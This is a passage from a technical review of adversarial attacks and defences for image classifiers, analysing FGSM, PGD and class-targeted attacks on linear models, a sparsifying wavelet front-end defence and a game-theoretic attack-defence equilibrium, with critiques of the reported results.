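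Squared loss causes a different problem in classification. With labels ±1, the loss is (1 − m)², where m is the margin, so it also penalises margins above 1. If the margin is 1.2 and the attacker can change it by up to 1.3, the largest loss is 2.25, at a margin of 2.5. Lowering the margin to −0.1 causes an error, but the loss there is only 1.21. FGSM therefore maximises the loss by making the classifier more confident in the right answer. Stepping in the direction that lowers the margin solves this.

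### Regression with several outputs

The closed form for squared loss requires a model with a single output. With several outputs, the weights form a matrix, and the best direction in which to change one feature depends on how the attacker changes the others. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, point out that the attacker must then maximise a convex function, which can have many local maxima. They conclude that the exact worst case is hard to find even for linear regression, but this is true only when the model has several outputs.

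The difficulty of finding the worst-case perturbation depends on the norm. Balda and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to move the outputs as far as possible in Euclidean distance when the residual is zero. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation is an eigenvector of JᵀJ, where J is the matrix that maps input changes to output changes. Under an ℓ1 budget, the best perturbation puts the whole budget on the feature whose column in J is longest. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker must choose a sign for every feature, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For this case, they use a greedy method that chooses the signs one at a time, starting with the feature that has the longest column, but it isn't guaranteed to find the optimum.

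### Several classes

A linear classifier with several classes computes one linear score zₖ per class. The difference between the score of a wrong class k and that of the correct class y is also linear, so one step finds its maximum. The largest difference the attacker can reach determines whether any attack succeeds. If wₖ is the weight vector of class k, the worst-case margin is

min over k ≠ y of [ z_y − zₖ − ε‖w_y − wₖ‖′ ]

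where the scores are those at the original input. FGSM on the cross-entropy loss need not find this minimum. The gradient of that loss is

sum over k ≠ y of pₖ (wₖ − w_y)

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. The gradient is therefore a blend of the directions towards all the wrong classes, with the most weight on the class that is most likely at the current input. The attacker may be able to reach another class more easily.

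Suppose the correct class is 0, the input has one feature, and the attacker may choose any δ between −1 and 1. Let the score differences be

z₁ − z₀ = −1 + 0.5δ
z₂ − z₀ = −4 − 5δ

At δ = 0, class 1 is about 20 times as likely as class 2, which outweighs its ten times smaller slope, so the cross-entropy gradient points towards positive δ. FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the differences are −0.5 and −9, and the classifier is still correct. At δ = −1 they are −1.5 and 1, so the classifier picks class 2. The attacker has little sign of this, because the loss rises from 0.33 at δ = 0 to 0.47 at δ = 1, though it would be 1.37 at δ = −1.

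PGD started at the input also ends at δ = 1, because each step to the right makes class 2 less likely and the gradient keeps its sign. The cross-entropy loss is convex in δ, with its minimum at about −0.127. PGD moves away from this minimum on whichever side it starts, so a uniform random start succeeds about 44% of the time. If PGD uses the margin instead, this falls to about 23%, because the margin depends on class 2 only where class 2 scores higher than class 1, below about δ = −0.55. The choice of loss can therefore change how many restarts the attacker needs, even on a linear model.

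The overall margin has a kink where the two wrong classes tie. Because of this kink, γ is 2.5 and the margin bound is −2, which is below the true worst case of −1. The separate bounds for each wrong class are exact: 0.5 for class 1 and −1 for class 2.

### Attacking each class in turn

Gowal and colleagues measured how often PGD misses an existing attack on random linear models. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, set the input to zero and allowed changes of up to 1. Over a million trials with three classes, PGD with two random restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which an attack existed. It always succeeded when the attacker could reach both wrong classes, but succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was reachable. With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. Good classifiers have few reachable wrong classes, so this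 kind of test is most likely to overestimate the robustness of the better models.

Their solution, called MultiTargeted, replaces the loss with the score difference zₖ − z_y for a single wrong class k and switches to another class at each restart. Gowal and colleagues prove that on a linear model with C classes, this finds an optimal attack within C − 1 restarts if the set of allowed inputs is convex. Each score difference is linear, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point, and the largest of these maxima is the worst case. With a plain ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, one step per class is enough. In the example above, attacking class 2 moves δ to −1 in one step.

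The guarantee concerns the margin, so it settles whether any allowed perturbation can cause an error, but it does not extend to the largest cross-entropy loss. Consider a model with two features, an ℓ∞ budget of 1, and

z₁ − z₀ = −1 + δ₁ − 0.1δ₂
z₂ − z₀ = −1 − 0.1δ₁ + δ₂

The cross-entropy loss is largest at δ = (1, 1), where it is 1.03. Both differences are −0.1 there, so the classifier is still correct. At (1, −1) the first difference is 0.1 and the classifier predicts class 1, although the loss is only 0.80. Within the budget, neither wrong class is ten times as likely as the other, so both entries of the gradient are positive and PGD ends at (1, 1) from every starting point. PGD can still succeed if the attacker checks every point it visits. With small steps, this works for about a quarter of uniform random starts. An attack that targets only class 1 reaches (1, −1) in one step.

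This difference also matters for adversarial training, which minimises the loss and not the error rate. In this example, the class-by-class attack gives the defender a lower loss than the true worst case. Ribeiro and colleagues designed their fast training algorithms for two classes. They leave an adversarial version of multi-class logistic regression to future work and suggest splitting the problem into two-class problems in the meantime.

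On networks, the advantage of MultiTargeted depends on how linear they are near the data. Gowal and colleagues prove that it is optimal for any model that is exactly linear throughout the budget, but they have no such proof for other networks. In 2019 they compared it with tuned PGD on three adversarially trained networks, giving both attacks the same number of gradient evaluations:

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Under MultiTargeted |
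|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on both CIFAR-10 networks, whose scores changed almost linearly near the test images. The MNIST network was less linear, and using the restarts on a single loss worked better there. A smaller MNIST network was more linear, and MultiTargeted did better on it.

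The choice of loss can also change which defence looks better. Gowal and colleagues tested two adversarially trained networks on ImageNet photographs, one with extra layers meant to remove adversarial noise. The network with these layers looked more robust under PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

Attacking every wrong class takes a lot of compute when there are many, so attackers usually select a few. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also divides each class's score by the norm of its gradient, to account for how quickly the score responds to the input. The one-dimensional example shows why this can help. Class 1 has the higher score but would need a change of 2 to overtake the correct class, while class 2 needs only 0.8. The paper reports an attack five times as fast as the best previous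 one, with a higher success rate. The attack chooses its targets by assuming that networks are almost linear at medium distances from the input, so its success is some evidence that linear reasoning is useful for choosing targets even when it cannot guarantee robustness.

### Budgets combined with pixel limits

If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a perturbation must satisfy both the norm budget and the pixel limits. Clipping one feature frees no budget for the others under an ℓ∞ norm, because each feature has its own limit. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, the features share one budget, so the attacker can use what was clipped from one feature to change others more.

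Suppose an attacker wants to raise a linear score with weights w = (3, 2), starting from the input x = (0.95, 0.5) with an ℓ1 budget of 0.2. Without pixel limits, the best step puts the whole budget on the first feature, which has the larger weight, and gains 0.6. But the first feature can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches the pixel limit of 1, so after clipping the gain is 0.15 and three quarters of the budget is unused. The best perturbation within the limits raises the first feature by 0.05 and the second by 0.15, for a gain of 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45.

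*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the general rule. Starting with the feature that has the largest absolute weight, the attacker pushes each feature to its pixel limit until the budget runs out. This needs only one gradient, so a single step is still enough on a linear score if the attacker accounts for the pixel limits when computing it. For inputs drawn uniformly from the pixel range, Croce and Hein find that the best step typically changes more than 2ε features. At ε = 12, a common ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10, that is more than 24 features, while the step that ignores pixel limits changes only one. Since one feature can change by at most 1, clipping that step leaves at least eleven twelfths of the budget unused.

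Taking more steps helps only if the attack uses a suitable step and projection. In the example, repeating the one-feature step gains nothing, because the gradient stays the same and the first feature is already at its limit. Moving both features in proportion to their weights, by 0.05w at a time, and projecting exactly onto the allowed set reaches the optimum in two steps. Earlier ℓ1 attacks instead projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped. With the same step size, this method settles at a gain of 0.35 instead of 0.45, because the ball projection reduces the change in the second feature to allow a change in the first that clipping then removes. Steps a tenth as large bring the gain to 0.44. Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never leaves a larger ℓ1 change than exact projection, and often leaves a smaller one. Exact projection takes essentially the same time.

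They also tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 12. Exact projection made the existing PGD attacks slightly stronger in almost all cases. Their full attack also adapts the step size and the number of features it changes. After 100 steps, it gave lower robust accuracy than SLIDE, an earlier PGD attack, on 11 of 12 networks. On one of these, accuracy was 37.1% under their attack and 48.8% under SLIDE. The exception was a network with masked gradients, where accuracy was 41.4% under their attack, 33.3% under SLIDE and 20.2% under an attack that used no gradients.

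ℓ2 budgets allow a simpler correction. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, directly calculate how much to enlarge a perturbation so that it has the full intended length after clipping. Earlier code approximated this factor by repeated trial. In the example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the clipped gradient step gains 0.37 and the rescaled one gains 0.54. For a linear score, the rescaled gradient step is the exact optimum, because the best perturbation moves every feature in proportion to its weight unless the feature has reached its limit. PGD that projects onto the ball and then clips again gains slightly less, about 0.52 with steps of length 0.05.

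### When more steps help

On a linear objective, the gradient is the same everywhere, so extra steps can only use budget that the first step left unused and cannot correct a wrong direction. On a convex loss such as squared error or cross-entropy, the gradient changes, but ascent moves away from the minimum and usually stays on the side where it started.

| Case | Do more steps from the same start help? | What finds the worst case |
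|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, zero residual | No, if PGD starts at the input | A random start, or trying both ends |
| Squared loss, random start that changes the residual's sign | No | Starting at the input, or trying both ends |
| Several outputs, squared loss, ℓ∞ budget | Not reliably | No efficient method is known for the general case |
| Several classes, cross-entropy | Not once the attack heads for the wrong class | Attacking each wrong class in turn |
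| ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget with pixel limits | Yes, with gradient steps and exact projection | One step computed for the combined limits |

For this reason, agreement between FGSM and PGD is weak evidence of robustness, even on a linear model. In the one-dimensional example with three classes, a thousand PGD steps from the input give the same wrong answer as one FGSM step. A defender testing a linear classifier under a plain norm budget can instead compute the worst-case margin for each wrong class directly.

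## A sparse-projection defence analysed on linear classifiers

An ℓ∞ attacker can lower a two-class linear classifier's margin by up to ε‖w‖₁, which grows with the number of features. A defender can train for smaller weights or filter the input to remove most of the perturbation. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) used a filter that keeps K of an input's N coefficients, and proved that it reduces the effect of an attack to about K/N of what it would be without the filter. The same group later applied this reasoning to neural networks.

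### Keeping the K largest coefficients

An image x with N pixels is a list of N numbers, and it can also be written as a weighted sum of N fixed patterns ψ₁, …, ψ_N. If the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, they form an orthonormal basis, and the weight of pattern k, called its coefficient, is ψₖ·x. Wavelets are a common choice of basis. They vary in size, and each is non-zero in only one part of the image. Most wavelet coefficients of a typical image are close to zero. An image is K-sparse in a basis if at most K of its coefficients are non-zero.

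The defence, a "sparsifying front end", computes all N coefficients, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image for the classifier. A K-sparse image passes through unchanged. If an attacker adds δ to such an image x and the front end still keeps the same K coefficients, the classifier receives x + Pδ, where P projects onto the K kept patterns and removes the rest of δ.

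The score then changes by w·Pδ, which equals (Pw)·δ. The defended classifier therefore responds to the attack like a linear classifier with weights Pw. Its linearisation error γ is zero as long as the kept coefficients stay the same, so one step is enough to find the worst case. Marzi and colleagues consider one attacker who knows only the classifier ("semi-white box") and another who also knows the front end ("white box"). For an input with label +1, the attacks are:

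| Situation | Perturbation | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| No front end | −ε · sign(w) | ε‖w‖₁ |
| Front end, attacker knows only the classifier | −ε · sign(w) | ε · (sign(w)·Pw) |
| Front end, attacker knows both | −ε · sign(Pw) | ε‖Pw‖₁ |

Suppose an image has four pixels, all equal to 0.5, and the front end keeps only the coefficient of the uniform pattern (½, ½, ½, ½). The classifier has weights w = (3, 1, −1, 1) and constant b = −1.7, so the margin is 0.3. With ε = 0.1, an attack on the undefended classifier lowers the margin by 0.6 and causes an error. The front end changes the effective weights to the projection Pw = (1, 1, 1, 1). An attacker who knows only the classifier then lowers the margin by 0.2, and the prediction stays correct. An attacker who also knows the front end lowers every pixel by 0.1, which reduces the margin by 0.4 and causes an error.

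### Where the factor K/N comes from

Marzi and colleagues average over random classifiers, drawing each weight independently from one distribution with mean and median zero. Without the front end, the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁. When the number of weights N is large, this is close to εNμ, where μ is the average absolute weight.

For the attacker who knows only the classifier, the quantity to average is

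sign(w)·Pw = sum over pixels m and n of Pₘₙ · sign(wₘ) · wₙ

When m and n differ, the two weights are independent and the term averages to zero; when m equals n, it averages to Pₘₘμ. The diagonal entries of a projection onto K patterns sum to K, so the average fall in the margin is εKμ. Dividing by εNμ gives K/N. The ratio converges to this value only as K grows. For K = 16 and normally distributed weights, the proof's variance bound allows a standard deviation of about 40% of the average.

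An attacker who also knows the front end can do more damage. Marzi and colleagues show that ‖Pw‖₁ is at most the sum of |ψₖ·w| · ‖ψₖ‖₁ over the kept patterns. This bound stays small if the patterns have small ℓ1 norms, because the typical size of ψₖ·w does not depend on N. If the ℓ1 norms grow no faster than log N, and the entries of the patterns and weights are bounded, the margin falls by at most K times a power of log N.

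If the weights are normally distributed, entry m of Pw has an average size of μ√Pₘₘ, so the average of ‖Pw‖₁ is μ times the sum of √Pₘₘ over all pixels. This sum is K if the kept patterns cover only K pixels in total, and √(KN) if they cover the whole image evenly. The attack therefore keeps between K/N and √(K/N) of its original effect, depending on the basis, or between 2% and 14% when the front end keeps 2% of the coefficients. Marzi and colleagues accordingly expect wavelets to work better than the discrete cosine transform, whose patterns are less localised.

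The assumption of random weights is strong. The averaging works only if the weights are independent of which coefficients the front end keeps, but training may put most of the weight on patterns that it usually keeps. If w consisted only of kept patterns, Pw would equal w and the front end would remove none of the attack's effect. The theorem therefore describes an average over random classifiers and guarantees nothing about a particular trained one.

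### When an attack changes the kept coefficients

The analysis also requires the perturbation to leave the set of kept coefficients unchanged. Let λ be the absolute value of the smallest kept coefficient and B the largest ℓ1 norm of any pattern. By Hölder's inequality, an attacker can change a coefficient by at most εB. A kept coefficient therefore stays at or above λ − εB in absolute value, and a discarded coefficient that was zero can reach at most εB. The kept set cannot change if

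λ/ε > 2B

In the four-pixel example, λ is 1. If the other three patterns come from the Haar wavelet, the simplest wavelet, then B is 2 and the condition holds for every ε below 0.25.

Real images are only approximately sparse, so their discarded coefficients are not exactly zero. The gap between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest discarded one must then exceed 2εB. Keeping fewer coefficients usually makes λ larger but also removes more of the image.

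If the set of kept coefficients changes, the defended classifier is no longer linear within the budget, and a single step calculated at the original image may target the wrong patterns. Marzi and colleagues found that when the front end kept many coefficients, the attack designed for the front end did less damage than the one that ignored it. Gopalakrishnan (2020), in *Signal Models for Robust Deep Learning*, describes a multi-step alternative that takes small steps and recalculates the kept coefficients after each one. The group considered this case unimportant in practice, since it arises when the budget is large enough for people to notice the changes or when the front end keeps so many coefficients that it gives little protection.

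### Results on handwritten digits

Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, tested the defence on a linear support vector machine that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. The front end kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients, or about 16 for a 784-pixel image, and the group retrained the classifier on the filtered images. The undefended classifier was right on 98.64% of clean images. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the accuracies under attack were:

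| Attacker | No defence | Front end |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the classifier | 0.25% | 98.37% |
| Knows the classifier and the front end | 0.25% | 95.37% |

In the first paper, Marzi and colleagues used a different wavelet and a slightly larger budget, about 0.12 on the same scale. Accuracy was 0% without the front end, and 97.31% and 94.62% with it. For other pairs of digits, keeping 1% to 5% of the coefficients worked best.

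The undefended figure is the classifier's true robust accuracy, because a one-step attack is exact without the defence. The defended figure of 95.37% is an upper limit, because the attack assumes that the projection keeps the same coefficients. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured the overlap between the coefficients kept before and after the attack, and found that this assumption held approximately for most images. The overlap was about the same whether or not the defence worked on an image, so changes in the kept coefficients do not seem to explain most of the failures. The experiment does not separate the effect of the projection from that of retraining, which gave the defended classifier different weights.

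### Extending the analysis to ReLU networks

Each ReLU acts as a switch that is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no switch changes, the network is exactly linear. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues write the output of a two-class network as v(x)·x − c(x), where v(x) and c(x) combine the weights and thresholds of the units that are on at x. If v₀ and c₀ are the values at the original input and v₁ and c₁ those at the perturbed input, the attack changes the output by

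v₁·δ + [ (v₁ − v₀)·x − (c₁ − c₀) ]

The first term has the same form as the change in a linear classifier's score, so Gopalakrishnan and colleagues apply the K/N result to it. The term in brackets is zero unless some units switch on or off. They argue that if few units switch, the first term dominates and the front end should weaken the attack about as much as it does for a linear classifier.

However, the first term uses the weights after the attack, so it differs from the one-step prediction. For example, a network with one input feature might have the output 10 · ReLU(x − 0.05). At x = 0 the unit is off and the gradient is zero, so a one-step attack does not change the input. At x = 0.1 the unit is on and the output is 0.5. The formula splits this change into a linear term of 1 and a switching term of −0.5, while the straight-line prediction from x = 0 is no change. The linearisation error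 γ for a budget of 0.1 is therefore 0.5, the whole change in output.

In a network with one hidden layer, an attack can switch a unit with input weights wᵢ and output weight aᵢ only if the unit's input is within ε‖wᵢ‖₁ of its threshold. Switching the unit therefore adds at most |aᵢ|ε‖wᵢ‖₁ to γ. Summing this amount over all the units that some allowed perturbation could switch gives an upper bound on γ. A linear analysis is thus reliable if perturbations within the budget can switch only a few units with small weights.

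### Switching in one step and over a whole attack

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove a theorem about switching for a single step of size δ, which is much smaller than ε. It assumes random weights and an input of length 1. Under these assumptions, the fraction of units that keep their state tends to 1 as the number of input features N grows. The theorem also requires, for every unit i with threshold bᵢ,

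δ ≤ |bᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖₁ − C

for some positive constant C that does not shrink with N. The group justifies this by pointing out that multi-step attacks spend their budget gradually.

The theorem does not limit switching over a whole attack. For example, suppose a unit is off and has a threshold of 0.05‖wᵢ‖₁, in a network with so many input features that wᵢ·x is negligible by comparison. A step of 0.01 raises the unit's input by at most 0.01‖wᵢ‖₁, which is too little to switch it on. Six such steps in the same direction can raise the input by 0.06‖wᵢ‖₁, which is enough, and a budget of 0.2 allows 20 steps. Reapplying the theorem after each step does not help, because its proof requires the weights to be independent of the input, and they no longer are once the attacker has used them to choose the first perturbation. A guarantee for the whole attack would need the condition to hold with the total budget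 ε in place of the step size δ.

Even for one step, the condition on the thresholds is strict, although the paper calls its assumptions mild. For random weights of fixed average size, ‖wᵢ‖₁ grows in proportion to N, so the thresholds must grow at least as fast. But the typical size of wᵢ·x does not grow with N. In a large network that meets the condition, almost every unit is therefore always on or always off for ordinary inputs, which makes the network nearly linear even before an attack.

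Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also counted switches during a 1,000-step attack with steps of 0.01, and report that the average percentage per step stayed relatively small. These counts do not measure how many units differ between the original input and the final one. If a different 1% of the units switched in each of 20 steps, 20% would have changed by the end.

The group recognised that an attacker could exploit switching. They suggest that, depending on the dataset and budget, an attacker might sometimes do better to use the whole budget at once, so that many units switch together. In an appendix, they mention that starting a multi-step attack from random points can also cause more switching.

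### One-step and multi-step attacks on a network

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested the defence on all ten digits with a four-layer convolutional network, keeping 3.5% of the coefficients. They also designed a "locally linear attack", because FGSM follows a blend of the directions towards all the wrong classes. Their attack treats each wrong class as a separate two-class problem, calculates the best step for each, and uses the step that raises a wrong class's score furthest above the correct class's score. With two classes and no front end, it is the same as FGSM.

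The table gives accuracies at ε = 0.2. Iterative FGSM is PGD started at the original image, and the momentum version also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

| Attack | Steps | No defence | Front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Locally linear | 1 | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Iterative locally linear | 100 | 7.36% | 74.38% |
| Iterative FGSM | 1,000 | 6.34% | 74.97% |
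| Momentum iterative FGSM | 1,000 | 6.99% | 73.55% |
| PGD, 100 random starts | 100 | 5.12% | 61.04% |

With the front end in place, testing with FGSM overestimates robust accuracy by at least 24 percentage points, and testing with the one-step locally linear attack overestimates it by at least 17. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), the group's first test on networks, used only one-step attacks. It reported a lowest accuracy of 84.04% at the larger budget of 0.25, with a different wavelet and 3% of the coefficients.

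Both one-step attacks were weaker than their multi-step versions, so these results do not support the idea that using the whole budget in one step does more damage. Larger steps strengthened the attack only when there were few of them. After 20 steps of iterative FGSM, the defended network's accuracy was 80.84% with steps of 0.01 and 75.32% with steps of 0.1, but after 1,000 steps it was about 75% with either size. The lower accuracy under PGD is consistent with random starts causing more switching, but PGD also made 100 attempts at each image, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

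The attacks also needed a gradient for the front end, which jumps whenever the set of kept coefficients changes. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried three approximations and reported the most damaging one for each attack. For the one-step locally linear attack, the accuracies were:

| How the attack handles the front end | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores it when computing the gradient | 82.02% |
| Projects onto the coefficients kept for the original image | 86.08% |
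| Projects, working out the kept coefficients again 20 times | 78.27% |

On a linear classifier whose kept coefficients do not change, projecting is optimal. On the network, ignoring the front end worked better than projecting unless the attack kept updating the set of coefficients. This suggests that changes in the kept set matter at ε = 0.2, even though the group found that most images approximately met the condition.

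### Larger budgets and colour images

The front end's protection weakened quickly as the perturbation budget grew. In a fuller version of *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, the group compared it with PGD adversarial training on MNIST at three increasing budgets, the second of which was 0.2. Accuracy under PGD was 92.18%, 61.04% and 13.15% with the front end, compared with 95.83%, 92.95% and 90.57% after adversarial training. The group attributes the drop to the theory, which covers only small perturbations, and says that sparse projections alone are not enough against large ones.

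Combining the front end with adversarial training gave no advantage over adversarial training alone when the training and test budgets were the same, but it helped when the test budget was larger. In one such test, adding the front end raised accuracy from 35.65% to 69.04%.

On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer network gave these accuracies with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 1,000-step PGD |
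|---|---|---|
| None | 91.11% | 11.32% |
| Front end | 62.30% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial training | 88.63% | 66.82% |
| Both | 88.02% | 67.21% |

On its own, the front end kept 3.5% of the brightness coefficients and 1% of the coefficients in each of two colour channels. Clean accuracy fell by almost 29 points, which suggests that so few coefficients do not represent these photographs well enough. In the combined defence, the front end kept 50% and 25%, far from the K ≪ N that the theory relies on, and it added only 0.4 points to adversarial training.

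The group prefers theoretical guarantees to adversarial training because experiments are the only way to check whether an adversarially trained network is robust. However, the evidence that the front end makes networks robust is also experimental. The group states that its defence withstands the gradient approximations that Athalye and colleagues used to break many other input-processing defences. No independent evaluation of the 2018 front end appears to have been published, so the evidence for this comes from the group's own attacks.

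A later design from the same laboratory is meant to remove the part of the perturbation that survives the projection. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, also keep only the largest coefficients, but replace each with +1 or −1. A small perturbation then has no effect unless it changes the sign of a kept coefficient or changes which coefficients the front end keeps. The front end's output is piecewise constant, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient attack has to use an approximation.

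## An equilibrium between a one-step attack and a smoothing defence

Marzi and colleagues fixed one defence, the sparsifying front end, and worked out the best attacks on it. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, asked instead which attack and defence are the best replies to each other. They proved that FGM, the one-step attack for ℓ2 budgets, is the best reply to every defence that adds a vector chosen without seeing the input. However, they calculated both players' payoffs on a linear approximation of the classifier, and PGD did more damage than FGM on one of their actual networks.

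### The game

In the game, a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score f(x). The attacker adds a perturbation a to the input and the defender adds a perturbation d, each of ℓ2 length at most ε, so the classifier receives x + a + d. Pal and Vidal treat the class of the unperturbed input as correct, so the margin m(x) equals |f(x)| and is positive before either player moves. The attacker scores +1 if the class changes and −1 if it does not, and the defender scores the opposite.

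Both players move at the same time, and each knows the other's strategy, which may be random. The attacker can choose a different perturbation for each input. The defender must add the same vector to every input, or draw it from a distribution that does not depend on the input. Pal and Vidal justify this restriction by pointing out that a defender sees only the perturbed input, not the original or its label. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer objected that many denoising defences, such as median filters, do adapt to the input. The restriction also excludes the sparsifying front end.

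The game replaces f with its linear approximation at the original input, f(x) + ∇f(x)·(a + d), to determine whether the class has changed. The combined perturbation a + d can be up to 2ε long, so the approximation has to hold over twice the attacker's budget.

### Why FGM is the best reply to every defence

After both moves, the margin on the tangent is

m(x) + ∇m(x)·d + ∇m(x)·a

The attacker controls only the last term, which FGM lowers as far as the budget allows, to −ε‖∇m(x)‖₂. This term does not contain d, so the same perturbation is best against every d, and the attacker gains nothing by knowing the defence.

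Pal and Vidal define the robust set R(x) as the defence vectors that make every attack on x fail:

R(x) = { d : ‖d‖₂ ≤ ε and m(x) + ∇m(x)·d ≥ ε‖∇m(x)‖₂ }

This is the part of the ball of radius ε on one side of a plane. It is the whole ball if x is at least 2ε from the boundary of the tangent model. It is never empty, because a defender protecting only one input could move that input ε away from the boundary and cancel the attack. Defence is difficult because the same vector has to be used for all inputs.

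Let φ(d) be the share of inputs whose robust set contains d. Against FGM, φ(d) is the robust accuracy on the tangent model, so the defender's best reply is a vector d* that maximises it. Choosing at random among several vectors gives the average of their φ values, which cannot exceed φ(d*). FGM and d* therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The attacker's average score is 1 − 2φ(d*).

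### A shift fitted to the classifier

On a linear classifier with score w·x + b, adding d to every input has the same effect as adding w·d to b. This raises the margins in one class and lowers those in the other by the same amount. Suppose w has length 1, ε is 1, and the margins are 0.7 in class +1 and 2 in class −1. FGM lowers every margin by 1, so the classifier gets every point in class +1 wrong. If the defender shifts all inputs by 0.5 in the direction of w, the margins become 1.2 and 1.5, and the classifier still labels both classes correctly under the attack.

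If both classes have margins of 0.7, no shift protects both. A shift of 0.5 along w protects class +1 but not class −1, which raises robust accuracy from 0% to 50% when the classes are equally large. More generally, a shift of length ε along w cancels the attack for one entire class, however small its margins are. On a linear classifier, the optimal shift therefore gives robust accuracy at least equal to the share of the larger class.

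A network's gradient varies between inputs, so the same shift can raise the margin for inputs in both classes. With the score |x| − 1, for example, a small move to the right does this at x = 2, in the positive class, and at x = −0.5, in the negative class.

The defender has to estimate φ from training inputs and find the vector that satisfies as many of their linear constraints as possible. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that this problem is NP-hard in general. Pal and Vidal look for an approximate solution with projected gradient descent over d, which took under ten seconds on MNIST. They also prove that the best shift for n training inputs approaches the best shift for the whole distribution, with a gap that shrinks like √(log n / n). But for two MNIST digits, with 784 pixels per image and roughly 12,000 training images, their bound on the gap is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. They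 report that convergence in their experiments was faster than the bound.

Pal and Vidal call this defence "randomized smoothing", which usually means adding Gaussian noise many times and taking a vote. Their defence takes no vote and needs no randomness, and one reviewer called the name misleading. Pal and Vidal conclude that defenders should fit the smoothing distribution to the classifier instead of using the same noise in every direction.

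### Accuracy on the tangent and on the network

For the experiments, Pal and Vidal trained four-layer ReLU networks to separate pairs of classes from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Their NeurIPS rebuttal gives the budget as ε = 4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to turn 16 black pixels white. Averaged over all 45 pairs in each dataset, accuracy on the tangent model was:

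| Attack | Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| FGM | None | 53.3% | 47.4% |
| FGM | Shift | 71.2% | 67.4% |
| PGD | None | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| PGD | Shift | 94.0% | 90.3% |

FGM appears much stronger than PGD, which Pal and Vidal present as agreement with their theory. But PGD could not have ranked higher, because on the tangent no perturbation of length ε can lower the margin more than FGM does. PGD follows the gradients of the actual network. Its first step here lands exactly on the FGM point, and the remaining nine cannot improve on it by this measure. If the final perturbation is at an angle θ to the FGM direction, it lowers the tangent's margin by ε‖∇m(x)‖₂ cos θ, which is half as much as FGM when θ is 60 degrees.

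If a network were linear throughout the budget, PGD would stay at the FGM point and accuracy would be the same under both attacks. On undefended MNIST networks, accuracy differs by almost 19 percentage points between the two attacks, which is evidence against the linearity that the theorem assumes.

For the digits 0 and 1, the appendix also gives accuracy on the network itself:

| Attack | Defence | Accuracy on the tangent | True accuracy |
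|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | None | 48.3% | 63.0% |
| FGM | Shift | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| PGD | None | 85.6% | 47.7% |
| PGD | Shift | 99.1% | 75.1% |

On the true network, PGD is the stronger attack with and without the defence. The tangent overestimates accuracy under PGD by 37.9 points without the shift and by 24 points with it. For FGM on the undefended network, it instead predicts many errors that do not occur.

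In an equilibrium, the attacker should not gain by changing attacks. Switching from FGM to PGD lowers the defended network's true accuracy from 95.6% to 75.1%, so FGM and the shift are not in equilibrium on this network. Pal and Vidal acknowledge in the appendix that PGD is the stronger attack and explain that it looks weaker than FGM because they score it on the linearised model. But when a reviewer asked whether PGD beats FGM against their defence, they answered no and cited the accuracies on the linearised model.

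The shift raises true accuracy under PGD by 27 points, but this figure probably overstates its value. Pal and Vidal computed the PGD perturbation on the undefended network and then added the shift. This makes no difference on the tangent, but a real network's gradients change when the input moves. Adding a constant vector to every input has the same effect as changing the thresholds in the network's first layer. An attacker who knows the vector, as the game allows, can therefore run PGD on the shifted network just as on an undefended one. The paper reports no such test.

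Pal and Vidal also used a crude version of PGD, with ten steps, each as long as the whole budget, and no random start. As printed, each step uses the sign of the score at the current point, which would send the attack back towards the correct class once it had crossed the boundary, although the code may use the original label. The 75.1% is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy. They don't report the shifted network's accuracy on clean images, which they leave to future work.

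### How close inputs are to bends

Pal and Vidal argue that their assumption is reasonable for ReLU networks. The decision boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces, and the assumption fails only for inputs within 2ε of a place where pieces meet. Because these places have zero volume, Pal and Vidal conclude that data should rarely lie near them.

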